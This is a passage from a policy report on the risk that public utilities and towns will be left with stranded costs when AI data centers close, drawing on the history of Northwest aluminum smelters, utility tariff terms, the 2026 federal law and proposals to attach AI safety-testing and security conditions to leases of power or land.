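Alcoa idled the smelter at the end of 2015, when aluminum was cheap, and more than 400 people lost their jobs. If the plant was still shut in mid-2017, the company would owe $67 million. As the date approached, Alcoa asked for more time. The district's commissioners agreed to take $7.3 million at once and put off the rest for a year, hoping the plant would reopen. It did not, and in 2018 Alcoa paid about $62 million. At the end of 2021 the company announced the smelter would close permanently.

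Chelan County was in a much better position than Bonneville had been in 2005. It had set the price of a shutdown years earlier, when Alcoa wanted the power, so in 2017 Alcoa was the one asking for a favor. The two payments came to slightly more than the original charge, so the commissioners gave the town another year in which its jobs might return, at almost no cost to their other customers.

The charge did not keep the smelter open, though. Wenatchee could make 184,000 tonnes of aluminum a year, so a loss of about $365 per tonne would have cost Alcoa $67 million in a year at full output. For a company facing losses of that size, paying the charge and staying shut was cheaper than running the smelter. The district also had less investment at risk than most utilities do, since it had built its dams decades earlier and could sell the power to others. A utility that had just built $600 million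 of lines for Alcoa would have recovered only about a ninth of that from the same charge.

### Grant County's rate for risky industries

Grant County's public utility district, a neighbor of Chelan's, addressed the risk by setting rates by type of industry. By 2018 cryptocurrency miners had asked the district for more power than the whole county was using. The miners could arrive within months and leave as quickly if coin prices fell. The commissioners created a rate class for "evolving industries" and charged it a higher rate, which took effect in April 2019 and rose in steps over three years.

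The district uses three tests to decide whether an industry belongs in the class.

- Concentration: would the industry make up so much of the district's load that its failure would leave a hole in revenue?
- Business risk: does the industry's income depend on something unproven or unstable?
- Regulatory risk: could a change in the law put the industry out of business?

A group of miners sued in federal court, arguing that the rate singled them out in violation of the Constitution and the state law requiring fair and nondiscriminatory rates. The trial court ruled for the district in 2020, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling in 2021. The decision depended on one district's evidence, but it is encouraging for other boards because it means a public utility can charge an industry more for being risky, as long as the utility explains its reasons before setting the rate.

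An AI training site would fail the concentration test in most rural districts. Whether it would fail the other two is debatable. AI companies have far more revenue than the miners of 2018 had, but many spend much more than they earn, and lawmakers are still deciding how to regulate them.

The higher rate protects a utility only if the utility saves the extra revenue. A premium of $10 per megawatt-hour on the 400 aMW site would bring in $35 million a year, or $280 million by the end of year eight, which would cover nearly two-thirds of the $440 million.

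### What utilities now put in their tariffs

Data centers can leave more easily than smelters could. CoBank, a lender to rural cooperatives, cites a McKinsey estimate that about 65 percent of the nearly $7 trillion going into data centers by 2030 will be spent on servers and storage, which owners can move elsewhere. Chips also become commercially obsolete within a few years, so a company can in effect leave by not replacing them.

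Many utilities have responded with large-load tariffs, published terms that apply to every customer above a certain size. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, reviewed these tariffs in 2026. The number of active and proposed tariffs has risen sharply since early 2025, according to Martucci's *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (2026). A ramp schedule sets how fast the customer's load will grow, so a site that builds slowly still pays for the capacity held for it.

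The average minimum load at which a tariff applies has also risen. A higher threshold suits a big private utility that does not want to burden ordinary factories. Copying it could be a mistake for a small public district, because a 60 MW site would fall below a 75 MW threshold and still double the district's load.

The table gives the terms at three private utilities. The last column applies each utility's terms to the invented case, in which $440 million is unrecovered after year eight, assuming that the minimum bill covers the lines.

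| Utility | Customers covered | Longest commitment | Minimum bill, share of contracted demand | Still stranded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ohio Power | Data centers above 25 MW | 12 years, including the ramp | 85% | $372 million |
| Dominion, Virginia | 25 MW and above | 14 years, including the ramp | 85% for lines, 60% for generation | $338 million |
| Indiana Michigan Power | 70 MW and above at one site | 12 years after a ramp of up to 5 | 80% | $296 million |

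Even the strongest of these leaves about two-thirds of the cost uncovered, because a line lasts 30 years or more and the customer commits for only 12 to 17. A higher minimum bill helps little. Raising Ohio's from 85 to 100 percent would recover only another $12 million. An upfront payment works much better, because the lines are already paid for if the customer leaves. Large AI companies can afford to pay upfront, which probably explains why utilities have come to rely on these payments.

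The terms also have to be public to be of much use to anyone else. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, describes how secret contracts and gaps between federal and state regulation can shift the cost of serving data centers to other customers. When a contract is confidential, residents can't read its terms and compare them with the next county's, as they could with a tariff, and the commissioners negotiating it have no neighboring county's contract to check it against.

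Regulators are still learning how to handle the losses. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission conducted its *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) to learn how other states treat the stranded costs of projects that "ultimately do not materialize." In May, Peter Cappers of Berkeley Lab spoke to a Montana legislative committee about the financial risks to utilities and the tariff designs that limit them (*The Potential Costs of AI & Data Centers*, 2026).

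State rules often do not cover public power. Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 requires contracts of at least ten years for data centers above 20 MW, but it applies only to private utilities. Umatilla Electric Cooperative, whose load grew more than sixfold in a decade, does not have to follow it.

Closures are more complicated for cooperatives because many buy power from a larger wholesale cooperative. The wholesale cooperative builds the plants and the local one signs up the customer, so both have stranded costs if the site closes. Tri-State, a wholesale cooperative in the Mountain West, wrote a High Impact Load Tariff with upfront payments to address this. CoBank's *A G&T coordinated approach to upstream cost allocation* recommends the tariff's language to other cooperatives, but also uses Tri-State's filing to show how hard it is to coordinate the two levels under federal rules.

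### The Tennessee Valley Authority's tariff

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is the largest public power provider in the country and sells to more than 150 local power companies. Axios' *TVA pledges to tackle "electric rate fairness" as data center demand surges* (2026) reported in February that data centers made up 18 percent of TVA's industrial load in 2025 and that TVA expected data center growth to double by 2030. TVA's chief executive, Don Moul, said the board would look for ways to keep new users from raising bills for families and other industries.

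By November, TVA had a large-load tariff in place and was promoting a $1.7 billion data center deal under it (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*). The protection in such a deal depends on how much the company would still owe if it closed the site early and on who has guaranteed the debt, not on the size of the deal.

TVA also plans a 1.5 GW gas plant by 2032. At $2,500 per kilowatt, a plausible price for such a plant now, it would cost $3.75 billion. If TVA recovered that over 30 years and its main customers left after 12, about $2.25 billion would remain unrecovered. The loss would probably be smaller, because the region is growing and the plant could serve other customers.

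TVA planned 17 nuclear reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, then cancelled eight in the early 1980s after demand fell short, and its customers paid for the unfinished work.

### The White House pledge

On March 4, 2026, seven technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands* reports that the companies promised to "build, bring, or buy" the new power generation they need. They also promised to keep their data centers from raising household bills. The White House expanded the pledge in July (Patel, 2026, *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*).

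A company that breaks the pledge faces embarrassment but no penalty. TechRadar's *Families, farmers and small businesses should not be forced* pointed out that the pledge was voluntary and gave no real detail about what the companies would pay for. The pledge also offers little to a town whose data center closes. A company that builds its own power plant reduces the risk to the utility, but when a company that buys power through the utility leaves, the utility is still bound by the commitments it signed on that company's behalf.

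The pledge may still be useful as evidence. Mondaq's *The New Political Economy of Data Center Power*, a legal commentary, predicts that consumer advocates will cite it in state rate cases as the standard the industry has accepted. A public utility could also cite it in a negotiation when asking a signatory to write its promise into the contract with a dollar amount.

### The 2026 Act

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026. Most of it speeds up permits for energy projects, but it also addresses data centers that leave. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) describes the main terms.

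- The law covers AI data centers, software-service facilities and cryptocurrency mines.
- A utility must get financial guarantees or other funding from the operator before it builds or upgrades anything for the site.
- An operator that ends its contract, or stops buying power, may still owe the grid costs assigned to it.
- The federal regulator FERC has 90 days, until early March 2027, to propose rules for sharing the costs.

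In the invented case, the utility would have to hold security before it started on the $600 million of lines, and the company that left after year eight could still owe the remaining $440 million. That goes well beyond a 12-year minimum bill. Evergreen Action, a climate group that supported the legislation, argued to skeptics in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) that families would not have to cover the costs if a data center shut down or never opened.

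It is less clear how much the law protects retail customers. EconoTimes reports that utilities may not assign households any extra retail costs tied to these sites. But *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's "Ratepayer Protection Floor" as policies that states could choose to adopt. The second reading fits the usual division of authority, in which states regulate the retail rates of private utilities and FERC regulates transmission between states. If it is right, customers' protection against paying for stranded power plants will vary from state to state.

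Goggin and colleagues at the consultancy Grid Strategies also estimated that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs under the bill, $35 billion more than under current policy. Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor, used the estimate, which *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) gives as a total for the next decade. The estimate depends on data centers arriving in the numbers expected. If fewer arrive, utilities will collect less but still owe the money on any lines they built early.

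### Does the Act reach public power?

The law probably does not apply directly to most public power sellers. Its transmission charges depend on FERC. The limits on FERC's authority that weaken its June orders for public power also apply here. The first reports of the signing describe duties for "utilities" and do not mention public power. FERC's proposed rules should show whether Congress meant to go further.

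The American Public Power Association's *Data Centers and Electric Infrastructure* (2026), a position paper from June, agrees that data centers must not impose costs or risks on existing customers, but opposes uniform federal mandates on cost allocation and retail rates. It argues that local boards need the flexibility to write terms that suit local conditions. The argument has some merit, because Chelan County wrote a stronger closure clause in 2008 than most regulators have required since.

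An exemption could also encourage AI companies to seek out public utilities that require smaller guarantees than private ones, and small districts competing for tax revenue may be tempted to accept them. A similar worry helped produce the large-load rule in 1980. In the Northwest, Bonneville's policy that "growth pays for growth" could provide some of the missing protection through the terms Bonneville sets for using its lines.

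Congress is already considering an exemption for part of the industry. The Senate passed S. 5848, which would amend the new law, by unanimous consent on the day the president signed that law. The House will probably vote on the bill on December 8, when it will need a two-thirds majority. Johnson (2026), a climate blogger who opposes the bill, explains in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* that it would excuse data centers that mainly provide internet access, telecommunications or related services from paying for grid upgrades.

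The environmental law group Earthjustice warned that the wording might also cover cloud computing and AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude, though it called the effect uncertain. A site used only to train models would have a weak claim to the exemption because it does not serve the public. Many large campuses will both train models and serve users, and their owners can switch chips between the two uses. If S. 5848 passes as written, FERC will have to decide how to classify a building whose use changes over time.

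### Risks that stay with the public

The customer that signs a power contract may be a company that exists only to own one site. The developer sets up the company, which leases the land and borrows to put up the building, while the chips belong to a tenant or the tenant's lenders. If the tenant leaves and the company goes bankrupt, American law lets the company reject the power contract, and the utility must claim whatever its deposit does not cover alongside the other creditors. If the utility recovers ten cents on the dollar, it would collect $44 million of a $440 million exit fee.

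The Supply System's bondholders made a similar mistake when they relied on 88 signatures without being sure that the signers could be held to them. A parent company's guarantee helps as long as the parent stays solvent. A letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the customer does not, is safer. If the bank charged 1 to 2 percent a year, security for the full $440 million would cost $4 million to $9 million annually. That is a small expense for a site that may cost tens of billions of dollars, so a refusal would suggest to the board that the developer's finances are weak. The Act requires guarantees, but how well they protect against a default will depend largely on which kinds FERC accepts.

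Other customers are harder to protect from the cost of power plants than from the cost of lines, because a utility can usually say which customer a substation is for but builds a plant for the combined forecast of everyone it serves. The Department of Energy raised this problem in an October filing about the grid operator PJM. According to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, the department wants continuous tracking of which projects enter service and which are delayed, reduced or cancelled, so that the customers responsible for new generation can be charged for it. Without such records, a company whose cancelled project helped justify a gas plant may owe nothing for it.

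Every one of these protections works best when customers leave one at a time. Suppose a utility serves five AI sites, each with a one-in-ten chance of closing within a decade and leaving the utility with $100 million in unrecovered costs. The expected loss is $50 million whether or not the closures are linked. But the chance of losing all five sites, and $500 million, is one in 100,000 if the closures are unrelated and one in ten if the sites all depend on the same boom and would close together.

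A downturn would also worsen every term in the stranded-cost calculation at once. Replacement tenants would be scarce, power freed by closed sites would push down resale prices, and the parent companies behind the guarantees might be in financial trouble. But cash collected in advance would keep its value. A board can also limit the share of its load that goes to one industry, though this means turning away some customers who are ready to pay.

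## What closed smelters left behind

Deposits and exit fees protect a utility's other customers, but they don't replace a town's payroll or clean up its soil. All ten Northwest smelters have closed permanently, and six of them made their last metal in 2000 or 2001.

| Smelter | Owner when production ended | Last metal | Jobs lost | The site now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vancouver, Washington | Vanalco | 2000 | 600 | Port terminal |
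| Troutdale, Oregon | Alcoa | 2000 | Unclear | Industrial park with warehouses |
| Tacoma, Washington | Kaiser | 2000 | Unclear | Port land |
| Mead (Spokane), Washington | Kaiser | 2000 | Unclear | Groundwater treatment continues |
| The Dalles, Oregon | Golden Northwest | By early 2001 | Unclear; 489 worked there in 1993 | Google owns much of the land |
| Longview, Washington | McCook Metals | 2001 | Unclear | Cargo dock, with cleanup under way |
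| Goldendale, Washington | Golden Northwest | 2003 | Hundreds | Concrete slabs and contaminated soil |
| Columbia Falls, Montana | Glencore | 2009 | About 90, after 175 in 2003 | Demolished; federal cleanup site |
| Wenatchee, Washington | Alcoa | 2015 | More than 400 | Closed; Alcoa monitors its wastewater |
| Ferndale, Washington | Alcoa | 2020 | Nearly 700 | An energy company plans to develop it |

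The Northwest Power and Conservation Council and Bonneville disagree about the last two dates, but statements from the owner, Alcoa, settle them. Alcoa (2021) announced Wenatchee's permanent closure that December and said the plant had been fully idle since 2015. In its 2023 release on Ferndale, Alcoa said production there stopped completely in the third quarter of 2020, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives October 2020. The Council's date of 2016 probably reflects the Ferndale shutdown that Alcoa called off. The job figures are rougher, because companies cut staff in stages and often reported one total for several plants.

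Owners were slow to call a closure permanent. Wenatchee was officially idle for six years, Columbia Falls for more than five and Ferndale for more than two. *Climbing out of the energy hole* (Hanners, 2020) cites a 2002 report in which the Council expected few smelters to close permanently. The owners had already paid for the plants and could restart them whenever metal was expensive and power cheap, while a formal closure would bring large cleanup bills. As long as a plant was idle, the town could neither count on the jobs nor reuse the land. When Alcoa closed Wenatchee, it expected to spend about $60 million over seven years, according to Seattle DJC's *Wenatchee Works* (2021). It expected to spend $85 million over three years at Ferndale.

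### Columbia Falls, Montana

Columbia Falls was the first smelter to restart after the power crisis, in March 2002. Bonneville was still paying the smelter's owner, the Swiss commodity trader Glencore, about $20 per megawatt-hour not to take federal power. For a while the market price was about the same, so the payments could cover the cost of market power for one potline.

That lasted about a year. By March 2003 power had reached $60 and the price of alumina had doubled, and the company laid off 175 of its 330 workers. Willy Strothotte, Glencore's chairman, told a trade paper that spring that a smelter like this was "an option", to run or shut down as the prices of power, alumina and metal changed. This made sense for a trader that had bought its smelters cheaply, but part of Columbia Falls's economy depended on steady wages.

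Hanners reports that the plant paid about twice the county's median income and supported 2.4 other jobs for each of its own. One deli owner's business fell 60 percent while the plant was shut in 2001 and 2002. After the 2003 layoffs, the U.S. Labor Department provided $619,278 for retraining and job searches, or about $3,500 per laid-off worker, and later approved further benefits for workers hurt by foreign competition. A reduced workforce ran part of the plant until October 2009. Flathead County's population grew by about 15 percent in the 2010s, so the wider area recovered, but few of the new jobs probably paid as well as the smelter had.

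Cleaning up the smelters has taken longer than their decline did. Smelting wears out the carbon linings of the pots, and the spent linings contain cyanide and fluoride. At Columbia Falls, both leached from old landfills into groundwater that flows towards the Flathead River. Glencore announced the smelter's permanent closure in 2015, and in 2016 the EPA added the site to the Superfund list, the federal program that makes past and present owners pay to clean up the worst contaminated sites. In January 2025, more than fifteen years after the smelter last produced metal, the agency chose to enclose the worst landfills behind an underground wall, at a cost of roughly $57 million. Some residents wanted the waste dug up and taken away, which would have cost far more.

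Glencore's subsidiary sued Atlantic Richfield, the oil company that had inherited the smelter from its founder, Anaconda, to make it share the cleanup costs. In 2021 a federal judge assigned 65 percent of those costs to the Glencore subsidiary and 35 percent to Atlantic Richfield. The smelter's owner had expected to make about $75 million, in 2001 dollars, from reselling power during the crisis, more than the cost of the planned remedy. None of the reported conditions on that money concerned cleanup.

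### Goldendale, Washington

The Goldendale smelter opened in 1971 beside John Day Dam on the Columbia. The Washington Department of Ecology describes the smelter as a pillar of the local economy, where several generations of a family often worked side by side. It closed in 2003, leaving contaminated soil and groundwater. In 2014 the landowner and Lockheed Martin, whose predecessor once ran the smelter, agreed to investigate the pollution at the state's direction.

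The state did not open a draft cleanup plan for public comment until April 2026, 23 years after production ended. Washington Department of Ecology's *Public comment period now open* (2026) explains that state law requires the cleanup whether or not anyone builds on the land. In practice, though, investors' plans are shaping the cleanup. NWPB (2026), a public broadcaster, reports that the state has divided the site into three parts. A company that wants to build a hydropower storage project would use the first, and the data center developer STACK Infrastructure is expected to use the second. Nobody plans to develop the third, and the state would have to clean it up itself.

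For the first part, the department plans a legal agreement with the buyer, FFP Project 101. According to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Columbia Gorge Aluminum* (2026), the draft plan would have the company dig out an old waste landfill and contaminated soil, and the agreement would make those duties enforceable. Buyers accept such terms because the agreement limits their liability for pollution they did not cause. This is a reasonable way to bring private money to a neglected site, but it works only where somebody wants the land.

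For about twenty years, hardly anyone reused the closed smelter site in Klickitat County. Renly, in *Hyperscale data center developer confirmed*, found that only the foundation and contaminated soil remained. Baumhardt (2026) reports that the manager of the company that owns the land now advertises his work on a data center there of more than a gigawatt, and Columbia Gorge News describes a proposed 1,200 MW battery. Developers have proposed at least six very large data centers in the county, which has 24,000 residents. According to News From The States' *Rural Klickitat County faces surge in data center proposals* (2026), they have requested up to 5,655.5 MW. If every project ran at full capacity, they would use about a quarter as much electricity as the whole Northwest did in 2025.

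### Why the smelters closed

Owners and analysts blamed the closures on expensive power, old plants, low metal prices and new smelters abroad. These causes overlap because new smelters abroad helped push down metal prices, and old plants use more electricity per tonne, so rate increases hurt them more.

Low aluminum prices alone cannot explain why the Northwest lost its smelters, because producers everywhere sell at much the same world price. That price fell by about 0.8 percent a year between 1960 and 2001, yet global output kept growing. A Columbia Falls spokesman said China's production rose from 2.8 million tons in 2000 to 5.1 million in 2002, as the Northwest industry collapsed.

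The price of power had risen much more in the Northwest. Terry Morlan, an economist at the Council, said in 2004 that power cost about $35 per megawatt-hour, up from about $5 before 1980. At 14.5 megawatt-hours per tonne, the increase added $435 to the cost of making a tonne of aluminum, which sold for roughly $1,500. General inflation explains only about a quarter of the rise in power prices.

The 2002 restarts support the same explanation. Once the market price of power fell to around $20, Columbia Falls, Ferndale and Goldendale resumed production. When the price jumped in early 2003, Columbia Falls shut two of its three working potlines within days.

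Cheap power did not revive every plant, however, and age seems to have made the difference. None of the five smelters built during the Second World War, at Vancouver, Longview, Troutdale, Tacoma and Mead, made metal again after 2001. Of the five built later, all but The Dalles did. The Council modeled 91 combinations of metal and power prices and forecast average smelter demand of 880 MW, compared with more than 3,100 MW at full capacity. Offering each plant 100 MW at $28 made little difference, because a smelter needed more than that to run profitably and would have had to buy the rest on the market.

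The Wenatchee smelter is the best evidence against blaming power prices alone for the closures. It bought electricity from its county's dams at a price based on cost, and Alcoa still idled it when aluminum prices were low. The smelter companies also had a reason to blame power prices, since they were asking Bonneville for lower rates.

Even so, the evidence favors power as the main cause. The region lost the cheap power that had drawn the smelters there, while the metal price mostly determined when each plant stopped and the plant's age mostly determined whether it restarted. Alcoa gave similar reasons at Ferndale, where Recycling Today reported that the plant lacked competitively priced power and would have needed heavy spending to restart.

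### Where the electricity went

At full output, the smelters used about 15 percent of the region's electricity. Much of the power they gave up was not surplus, because Bonneville had sold more power than it could supply from October 2001 onward. At first, the closures saved Bonneville from buying power at crisis prices.

By early 2004, new gas plants, conservation and a weak economy had also helped to produce a regional surplus, which the Council put at 1,000 average megawatts through 2008. Bill Drummond, of the Montana utility group, said public utilities and cooperatives were entitled to about 7,000 MW, close to everything Bonneville had to sell. Their growing demand gradually absorbed the power the smelters had used, and Bonneville sold the remaining surplus on the market. Transmission lines could carry the electricity to other buyers, but the workers' houses and the county's tax base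 could not move.

Selling freed power is harder for a small system. Big Rivers, a cooperative in western Kentucky, supplies wholesale power to three local cooperatives. Two aluminum smelters, at Hawesville and Sebree, had once provided about two-thirds of its load and revenue, but in 2013 and 2014 they stopped buying from it and began buying on the market. WEKU's *PSC Approves Big Rivers Plan to Sell Power to Nine Ky Cities* (2016) reported that the state regulator had approved new sales to as many as nine cities. The sales would cover part of the fixed costs that other customers would otherwise have paid. Replacing even some of the smelters' business had taken more than two years.

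### Buying a smelter for its grid connection

The Hawesville smelter later closed and is now becoming an AI site. Century Aluminum idled it in June 2022, blaming "soaring energy prices," as quoted in Fastmarkets' *Century’s Hawesville smelter to close as energy soars, Aluminium prices slump*. The company planned to idle it for up to a year but never restarted it. More than 600 people lost their jobs, and the county's revenue from its occupational tax on earnings fell by about 22 percent. *Century Aluminum Sale to TeraWulf Brings New Data Center Plans* (Boling, 2026) reports that county leaders first tried to bring the smelter back.

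In February 2026 Century sold the 750-acre site to an affiliate of TeraWulf, a data center developer that began in cryptocurrency mining, for $200 million in cash and a 6.8 percent stake in the redevelopment. *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* (Plautz 2026), citing the company's federal filings, reports that TeraWulf was buying high-voltage lines, a live substation and a connection to the regional grid with about 480 MW available. TeraWulf plans to remove the potlines.

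Power had been the valuable part of a smelter before. In 2001 McCook Metals received more for leaving Longview's federal power unused than it had just paid for the plant. A year later Glencore offered only $24 million for the Vancouver smelter, which had relied heavily on the open market for power.

The lease at Hawesville shows what the grid connection is worth now. In July, TeraWulf (2026) announced that Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, would rent 401 MW of computing capacity there for 20 years, for about $19 billion. That averages $950 million a year, so eleven weeks of rent would match the site's cash price of $200 million. TeraWulf still has to pay for the buildings, and Seattle DJC's *Fluor to build $4B data campus* (2026) reported a construction contract for three of them in November. But a developer starting on empty land could wait years for grid studies, transformers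 and new lines, and each year of delay would postpone about $950 million in rent, so paying $200 million to avoid even one year of delay makes sense.

TeraWulf describes the campus as a reuse of existing infrastructure and "not a new or incremental load on the local grid." That is fair for the power lines, because the smelter needed 482 MW around the clock, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission, and the data center's contract is for the same amount. It is less convincing for generation, because the smelter will have been off for about five years when the first computers start in late 2027, and other customers have since used the plants that once supplied it.

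In August the commission approved the electricity contract between TeraWulf and Big Rivers, the cooperative that lost the smelters. Niemeyer (2026), in *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County*, reports that TeraWulf must pay for its power bought on the market and for its own transmission upgrades, and that the contract includes protections in case it uses much less power than expected. An environmental lawyer warned that other customers could still pay regional transmission costs. The company attests to at least 90 jobs, about 15 percent of what the smelter had, and the commission noted that local tax revenue was "not guaranteed." Mike Baker, the county's economic development director, said a hundred jobs would be more than an empty smelter provides.

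The sale of the Hawesville smelter ended any hope of a restart, though AI had not caused its closure. Home (2026), in *Power trumps tariffs as another US aluminum smelter shuts*, saw the sale as evidence that technology companies can outbid smelters for power even with a 50 percent tariff protecting American metal. Century had chosen Oklahoma for its replacement plant, which is unlikely to produce metal before 2030.

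Other smelter sites are also attracting data centers and bitcoin mines. Google opened a data center at The Dalles in 2006 and later acquired former smelter land nearby for expansion. Riot Platforms runs a bitcoin mine beside a closed Alcoa smelter at Rockdale, Texas. Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026) reported in April that Alcoa was trying to sell ten former American smelter sites, and that the bitcoin company NYDIG was close to buying one of them, Massena East in northern New York.

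A connection is worth much less if the buyer cannot get permission to use it. In July New York paused permits for data centers of 50 MW or more. By September the pause had frozen the buyer's plan for a 635 MW campus at Massena, and Alcoa still had not completed the sale, according to *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026) in Marcellus Drilling News, a trade newsletter hostile to the pause.

### What an abandoned AI site would leave

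No company has yet abandoned a large site built for AI training, so any account of what one would leave is partly guesswork, though the physical parts are easier to predict. An owner that closed a site would probably sell or move the newer chips and servers and scrap the rest, which would be worth little by then. The building's shell, the substation and the power lines can last for decades.

A closed AI training site would be far cleaner than a closed smelter. It would leave batteries, coolant, old servers and the diesel tanks for its backup generators. At 1.5 kW per chip, a one-gigawatt site would hold about 670,000 chips. If eight of them fit in a server weighing 130 kg, the servers would come to about 11,000 tonnes, much of it metal that recyclers want. A leaking tank can contaminate groundwater, but a data center has nothing comparable to the cyanide-bearing waste that smelters left in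 unlined landfills over decades. A site that generates its own power from gas would also leave a power plant to dismantle.

It is much harder to say whether anyone would want the empty buildings. New chips may need different cooling, stronger floors or more power per rack than an old hall can provide, and TeraWulf's plans for Hawesville show that a buyer may keep the power connection and demolish everything else. A warehouse company would have little use for hundreds of megawatts. The 20-year lease at Hawesville is meant to keep the site occupied, but Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks 20-year lease with TeraWulf* (2026) cautioned that the lease assumes Anthropic will still exist, and be much larger, in 20 years.

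Owners of a failing site may first try to find a new use for it, as a struggling bitcoin mine in New York is doing. The Greenidge plant on Seneca Lake, a power station with more than 20,000 computers, has renamed itself Vulcan and wants to become an AI data center. Mantius (2026), in *Dresden power plant could shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers*, calls this an emergency pivot from a failing business. The new plan needs more power than the existing connection provides, and the company is asking the grid for another 200 MW, according to Misdary (2026) in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*. Greenidge also had a booming industry to move into, which an AI site that closes in a slump might not have.

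The Goldendale smelter site lay beside a major dam and its transmission lines, but it attracted no large new user through the 2010s, when the region's demand for electricity barely grew. Developers came when power became scarce. An abandoned AI site could sit empty just as long if the AI boom ended with plenty of power and few buyers. A county that wants the buildings removed from an empty site would need to secure the demolition money while the owner is still solvent, as many counties already do for wind farms.

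## Attaching oversight conditions to public power

A county has good reason to ask a data center for demolition money, because it would be left with the empty buildings if the data center closed. A utility's reason for asking an AI company to test its models for dangerous abilities is weaker, since most of the people at risk from untested models would live far from the utility's lines. Still, public sellers and landowners have something AI companies badly want, and they can ask for more than money in return.

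An oversight condition is a contract term that makes a company's access to power or land depend on security, safety testing, reporting or inspection. It needs a clear duty, evidence of whether the company has met it, someone competent to judge the evidence, and a penalty that the seller would be willing to use. The table lists four possible conditions, from easiest to hardest to enforce.

| Duty | Evidence | Who checks | Possible penalty |
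| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep control of the site in approved hands | Ownership records, updated after each change | Government security reviewers | Ending the lease |
| Report the number and type of chips on site | Inventory, compared with the electricity meter | Utility engineers | No power for the next building |
| Protect model files from theft | Security audits and staged break-ins | Specialist auditors | Loss of a deposit |
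| Let outsiders test models before release | The testers' own results | Government AI experts | Hard to design, because the utility suffers no direct loss |

### The breakup of Alcoa's monopoly

In the 1937 Act that governs Bonneville's sales, Congress wanted the agency's lines to spread the power widely and "prevent the monopolization thereof by limited groups." The Act gave public buyers preference and required utilities that bought the power to resell it at reasonable and nondiscriminatory rates and to keep their rate schedules on file with the administrator. That condition was enforceable because rates are published and a power agency understands them. But it applied only to resale, so it did not stop a few aluminum companies from using much of the power themselves.

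The government had more control over the aluminum market because it owned many of the plants. Alcoa had been the only American producer of new aluminum until Reynolds began smelting in 1941. During the war the Defense Plant Corporation paid for more than half of the country's smelting capacity, and Alcoa ran most of it under lease. In 1945 a federal appeals court found that Alcoa had illegally monopolized the market, but it put off deciding on a remedy until the government had disposed of the war plants.

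The government then sold plants to Reynolds and Kaiser at low prices to encourage competition, as the Northwest Power and Conservation Council recounts. Kaiser, a construction and shipbuilding business, had never run a smelter. By 1950 Alcoa owned about half of American smelting capacity, Reynolds about 31 percent and Kaiser about 18 percent. A federal judge decided that year not to break up Alcoa.

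Power contracts made these sales workable, because a smelter was worth little without a power supply and the wartime plants in the Northwest bought most of their electricity from Bonneville. Bonneville later supplied two more entrants, Anaconda at Columbia Falls and Harvey at The Dalles. But it also kept selling to Alcoa at the same published rate, so the choice of buyers for the plants changed the market more than any term in a power contract did.

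Judged by market share, the policy worked for about half a century, until Alcoa bought Reynolds in 2000. It did less for price competition, because the three companies usually changed prices together in the 1950s. The policy was easy to enforce because the government chose each buyer once and did not have to monitor how Kaiser ran its potlines for the next twenty years. A condition on AI development would need continuing monitoring.

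### The January 2025 order on federal land

The closest American attempt to do this for AI offered federal land instead of power. President Biden's order of January 14, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites to lease for "frontier" AI data centers. A frontier data center was one that could train a model roughly as good as the best of its time. Builders were to aim for full operation by the end of 2027.

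Applicants had to describe the training they planned and their security measures. The leases themselves were to include several kinds of condition.

- **Security:** Companies had to follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Commerce Department would choose the standards.
- **Evaluation:** Owners or operators had to sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department. The agreement would support research and tests on models built or run at the site, to find national-security and other serious risks.
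- **Investors:** Companies had to report who was financing the site and the models, and exclude anyone the two departments considered a security risk.
- **Government use:** Companies had to offer their models to the government for national-security work on terms at least as good as the market's.
- **Cost:** Companies had to pay for everything, including environmental reviews, power lines, new clean power plants, market-rate rent and eventual removal.

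The evaluation term was the most novel and one of the weakest. It set no standard that a model had to meet, and the institute would have had no power to delay a release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed voluntary testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, so the term would mainly have brought in other companies. The order also called for regulations with penalties, but those were meant to protect computing hardware. All the lease terms applied only as far as each department's existing legal authority allowed.

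President Trump revoked the order after 190 days. Its replacement, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), speeds up permits for large projects, including data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand. It also proposes financial support and keeps federal land available, but it has no testing requirement.

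The next day the Energy Department picked four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). It began asking for proposals in September, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, so none of its leases could have included the January terms.

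A lease signed under the first order would have bound the company after the order was gone, although a new administration could have chosen not to enforce it. The smelters' twenty-year contracts also outlasted several administrators. A government that wants a condition to last has to put it in signed contracts or a statute before it loses office.

### What the Energy Department asks for now

The terms for land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) show which conditions survived.

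| Subject | January 2025 order | Oak Ridge terms, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
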